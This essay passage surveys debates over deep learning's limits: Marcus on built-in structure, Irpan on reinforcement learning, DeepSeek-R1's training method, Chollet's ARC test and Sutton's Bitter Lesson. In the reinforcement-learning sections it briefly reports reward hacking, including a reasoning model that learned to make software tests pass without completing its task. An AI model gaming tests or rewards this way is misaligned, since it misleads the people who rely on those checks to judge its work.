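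AlphaGo Zero seemed to be a counterexample, since DeepMind had described it as starting from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) replied that engineers had built in much of its design, above all the tree search. He pointed out that DeepMind's Atari player had much less built in, and suspected that it would have failed at Go. He considered AlphaGo Zero a hybrid of the kind he recommended, and saw no reason to expect the same machinery to work outside games where both players see everything.

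Pretrained language models overturned several of these judgements. GPT-3 could use an invented word correctly after reading a definition. Marcus had written that common-sense questions, such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, lay essentially outside what deep learning was suited to. Chatbots now answer them routinely. He had also proposed four harder tests for AI, including reasoning about school science. In 2019 Aristo, a system from the Allen Institute for AI that relied heavily on models like BERT, scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in New York's eighth-grade science exam. Language models can now answer open-ended questions about a text, another of his tests. His doubts hold up much better for the test in which a robot builds tents or shelves from instructions.

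He was right that networks can fail on inputs unlike their training data, as the ring attacks on KataGo later showed. He was also right that they need a lot of data, since a language model is trained on far more text than any person could read. But training on almost everything people have written leaves fewer ordinary questions outside the training range, so failures on unfamiliar inputs matter less than he expected. Hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods had mixed results. AlphaProof uses a symbolic proof checker but relies on its neural network to find the proof. Even MuZero kept a built-in tree search.

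### Irpan on reinforcement learning

Alex Irpan, who worked on reinforcement learning at Google, wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018) that when people asked him whether the method could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't. He believed this answer was right at least 70% of the time.

Reinforcement learning needed too much experience. One of the best Atari-playing programs of 2017 took 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play at 60 frames a second, to match a typical human score on games that people pick up in minutes. Training was also unreliable. When Irpan trained a program to balance a simulated pendulum, three of ten runs failed even though they differed only in their random seed, and by the field's standards this still counted as working.

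Rewards were also hard to design. Researchers who wanted a robot arm to lift a block rewarded it for the height of the block's bottom face, and the arm learned to tip the block over. In a boat-racing game, a program collected power-ups indefinitely because they were worth more than finishing the race. A text summariser trained to maximise an automatic score wrote nonsense even though it got the best score.

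Irpan accepted that AlphaGo and the Dota 2 bot were real successes. In both cases, experience was easy to generate, researchers had simplified the problem, the program could play against itself, and winning gave a clear reward that was hard to cheat. Few practical problems met these conditions, and he could find only two commercial uses, both at Google.

Two years later, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new methods had tackled most of these problems. Reinforcement learning came into wide use in a different way. Developers first trained a model by a quicker method, then used reinforcement learning only to fine-tune it. Irpan had listed this approach among the plausible futures, and had also suggested learning the reward from human ratings. OpenAI did both with InstructGPT in 2022. It trained a reward model on people's rankings of answers, then adjusted a GPT-3 model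 with proximal policy optimization, the algorithm used in the Dota project. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

### Reinforcement learning in reasoning models

Reasoning models took this further by writing out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, with reinforcement learning rewarding chains that end in a correct answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. It solved 74% of problems on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, with one attempt each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

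OpenAI published few details, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1*. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, and a simple program checks the final answers. A solution with reward *r*<sub>i</sub> gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the steps in correct solutions more probable, using the same kind of clipping as OpenAI Five. Comparing solutions within a group removes the need for a value network.

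DeepSeek applied this directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search but couldn't get it to work well, because text offers far more possible continuations than a chess position and a good value model was hard to train. In working without tree search, reasoning models are closer to the Dota bot than to AlphaZero.

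Irpan's conditions fit this success well. A computer can check answers in mathematics and code, the model can produce unlimited attempts, and after pretraining some attempts succeed from the start. His warning about rewards also still applies. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for this training because the model could learn to exploit them. In 2025 OpenAI reported that a reasoning model in training had learned to make software tests pass without completing the task.

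It is less clear how much reinforcement learning adds to what a model already knows. Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original models solved at least as many when given hundreds of attempts. In those experiments, training mostly made models produce good answers more often. That is still a large practical gain, and it seems unlikely that repeated sampling from a pretrained model alone would have found the long proofs of 2026.

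### Chollet's measure of intelligence

François Chollet, a Google engineer who created the programming library Keras, objected to how researchers used milestones as evidence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that high skill shows little about intelligence if the developers could produce it through unlimited practice or built-in knowledge. OpenAI Five, one of his examples, had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years, but members of the public still found ways to beat it within days.

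Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights and averages in his full formula, each task contributes

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}$$

If a system masters a task with a difficulty of 10 using 5 units of prior knowledge and 5 of experience, it scores 1. A system that uses the same prior knowledge but 995 units of experience scores 0.01. Nobody knows how to calculate these quantities for a real system, so Chollet also published a test, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, which makes practice less useful.

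For several years, making language models larger barely improved their scores on Chollet's ARC test. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough, though not AGI. He had been right that enlarging pretrained models would not be enough for this test. But o3 was still a language model, trained with reinforcement learning and given more computation for each answer. OpenAI had also included most of the public practice puzzles in its training.

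By Chollet's definition, a system that needs thousands of times more practice than a person is less intelligent, whatever it achieves. Results can't refute a definition, but they do weaken the idea that skill gained through massive training must remain narrow. Developers have now trained AI to a high enough level in enough fields for it to solve problems that no person had solved.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

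Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, reached almost the opposite conclusion to Marcus's. In "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay from March 2019, he wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argued that when researchers build their own knowledge into a system, it helps at first and is satisfying, but methods based on search or learning overtake such systems as computing gets cheaper. He gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples.

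Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in "A Better Lesson". He argued that people had designed the convolutional networks that succeeded in vision and had chosen and labelled the data, so human ingenuity was still needed, but in different places. He also objected to the amount of energy the approach used and doubted that chips would keep improving at the old rate. Deep Blue also relied heavily on human chess knowledge, which weakens Sutton's chess example.

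A 2020 test on images partly reconciled the two sides. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced convolution with a nearly standard Transformer, which has much less built-in knowledge of how images work. The Transformer did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but slightly better when trained on 300 million. Built-in structure helped when data were scarce, as Marcus would expect, and lost its advantage as data and computation grew, as Sutton would expect.

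Language models only partly fit the essay's lesson. They apply enormous amounts of computation to a simple objective, but they learn from human writing, and Sutton himself has questioned whether they are a good example. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), he and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, argue that models can't keep improving by imitating people, because they have already used most of the high-quality human data and imitation can't produce discoveries that people haven't made. They expect agents to learn mainly from their own actions over long periods, with rewards based on measured results, such as health data or exam scores, instead of a person's opinion of an answer. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more.

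AlphaProof and DeepSeek's model support the claim that practice can take a system beyond its human examples. But both began with a model pretrained on human data, unlike AlphaGo Zero, and no one has produced a capable language model by self-play from random weights. The claim is most convincing in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result within seconds or minutes. An agent that gives medical or business advice may not get feedback for months, and it has to learn from a reward that someone designed. Most of the failures Irpan found involved such rewards.
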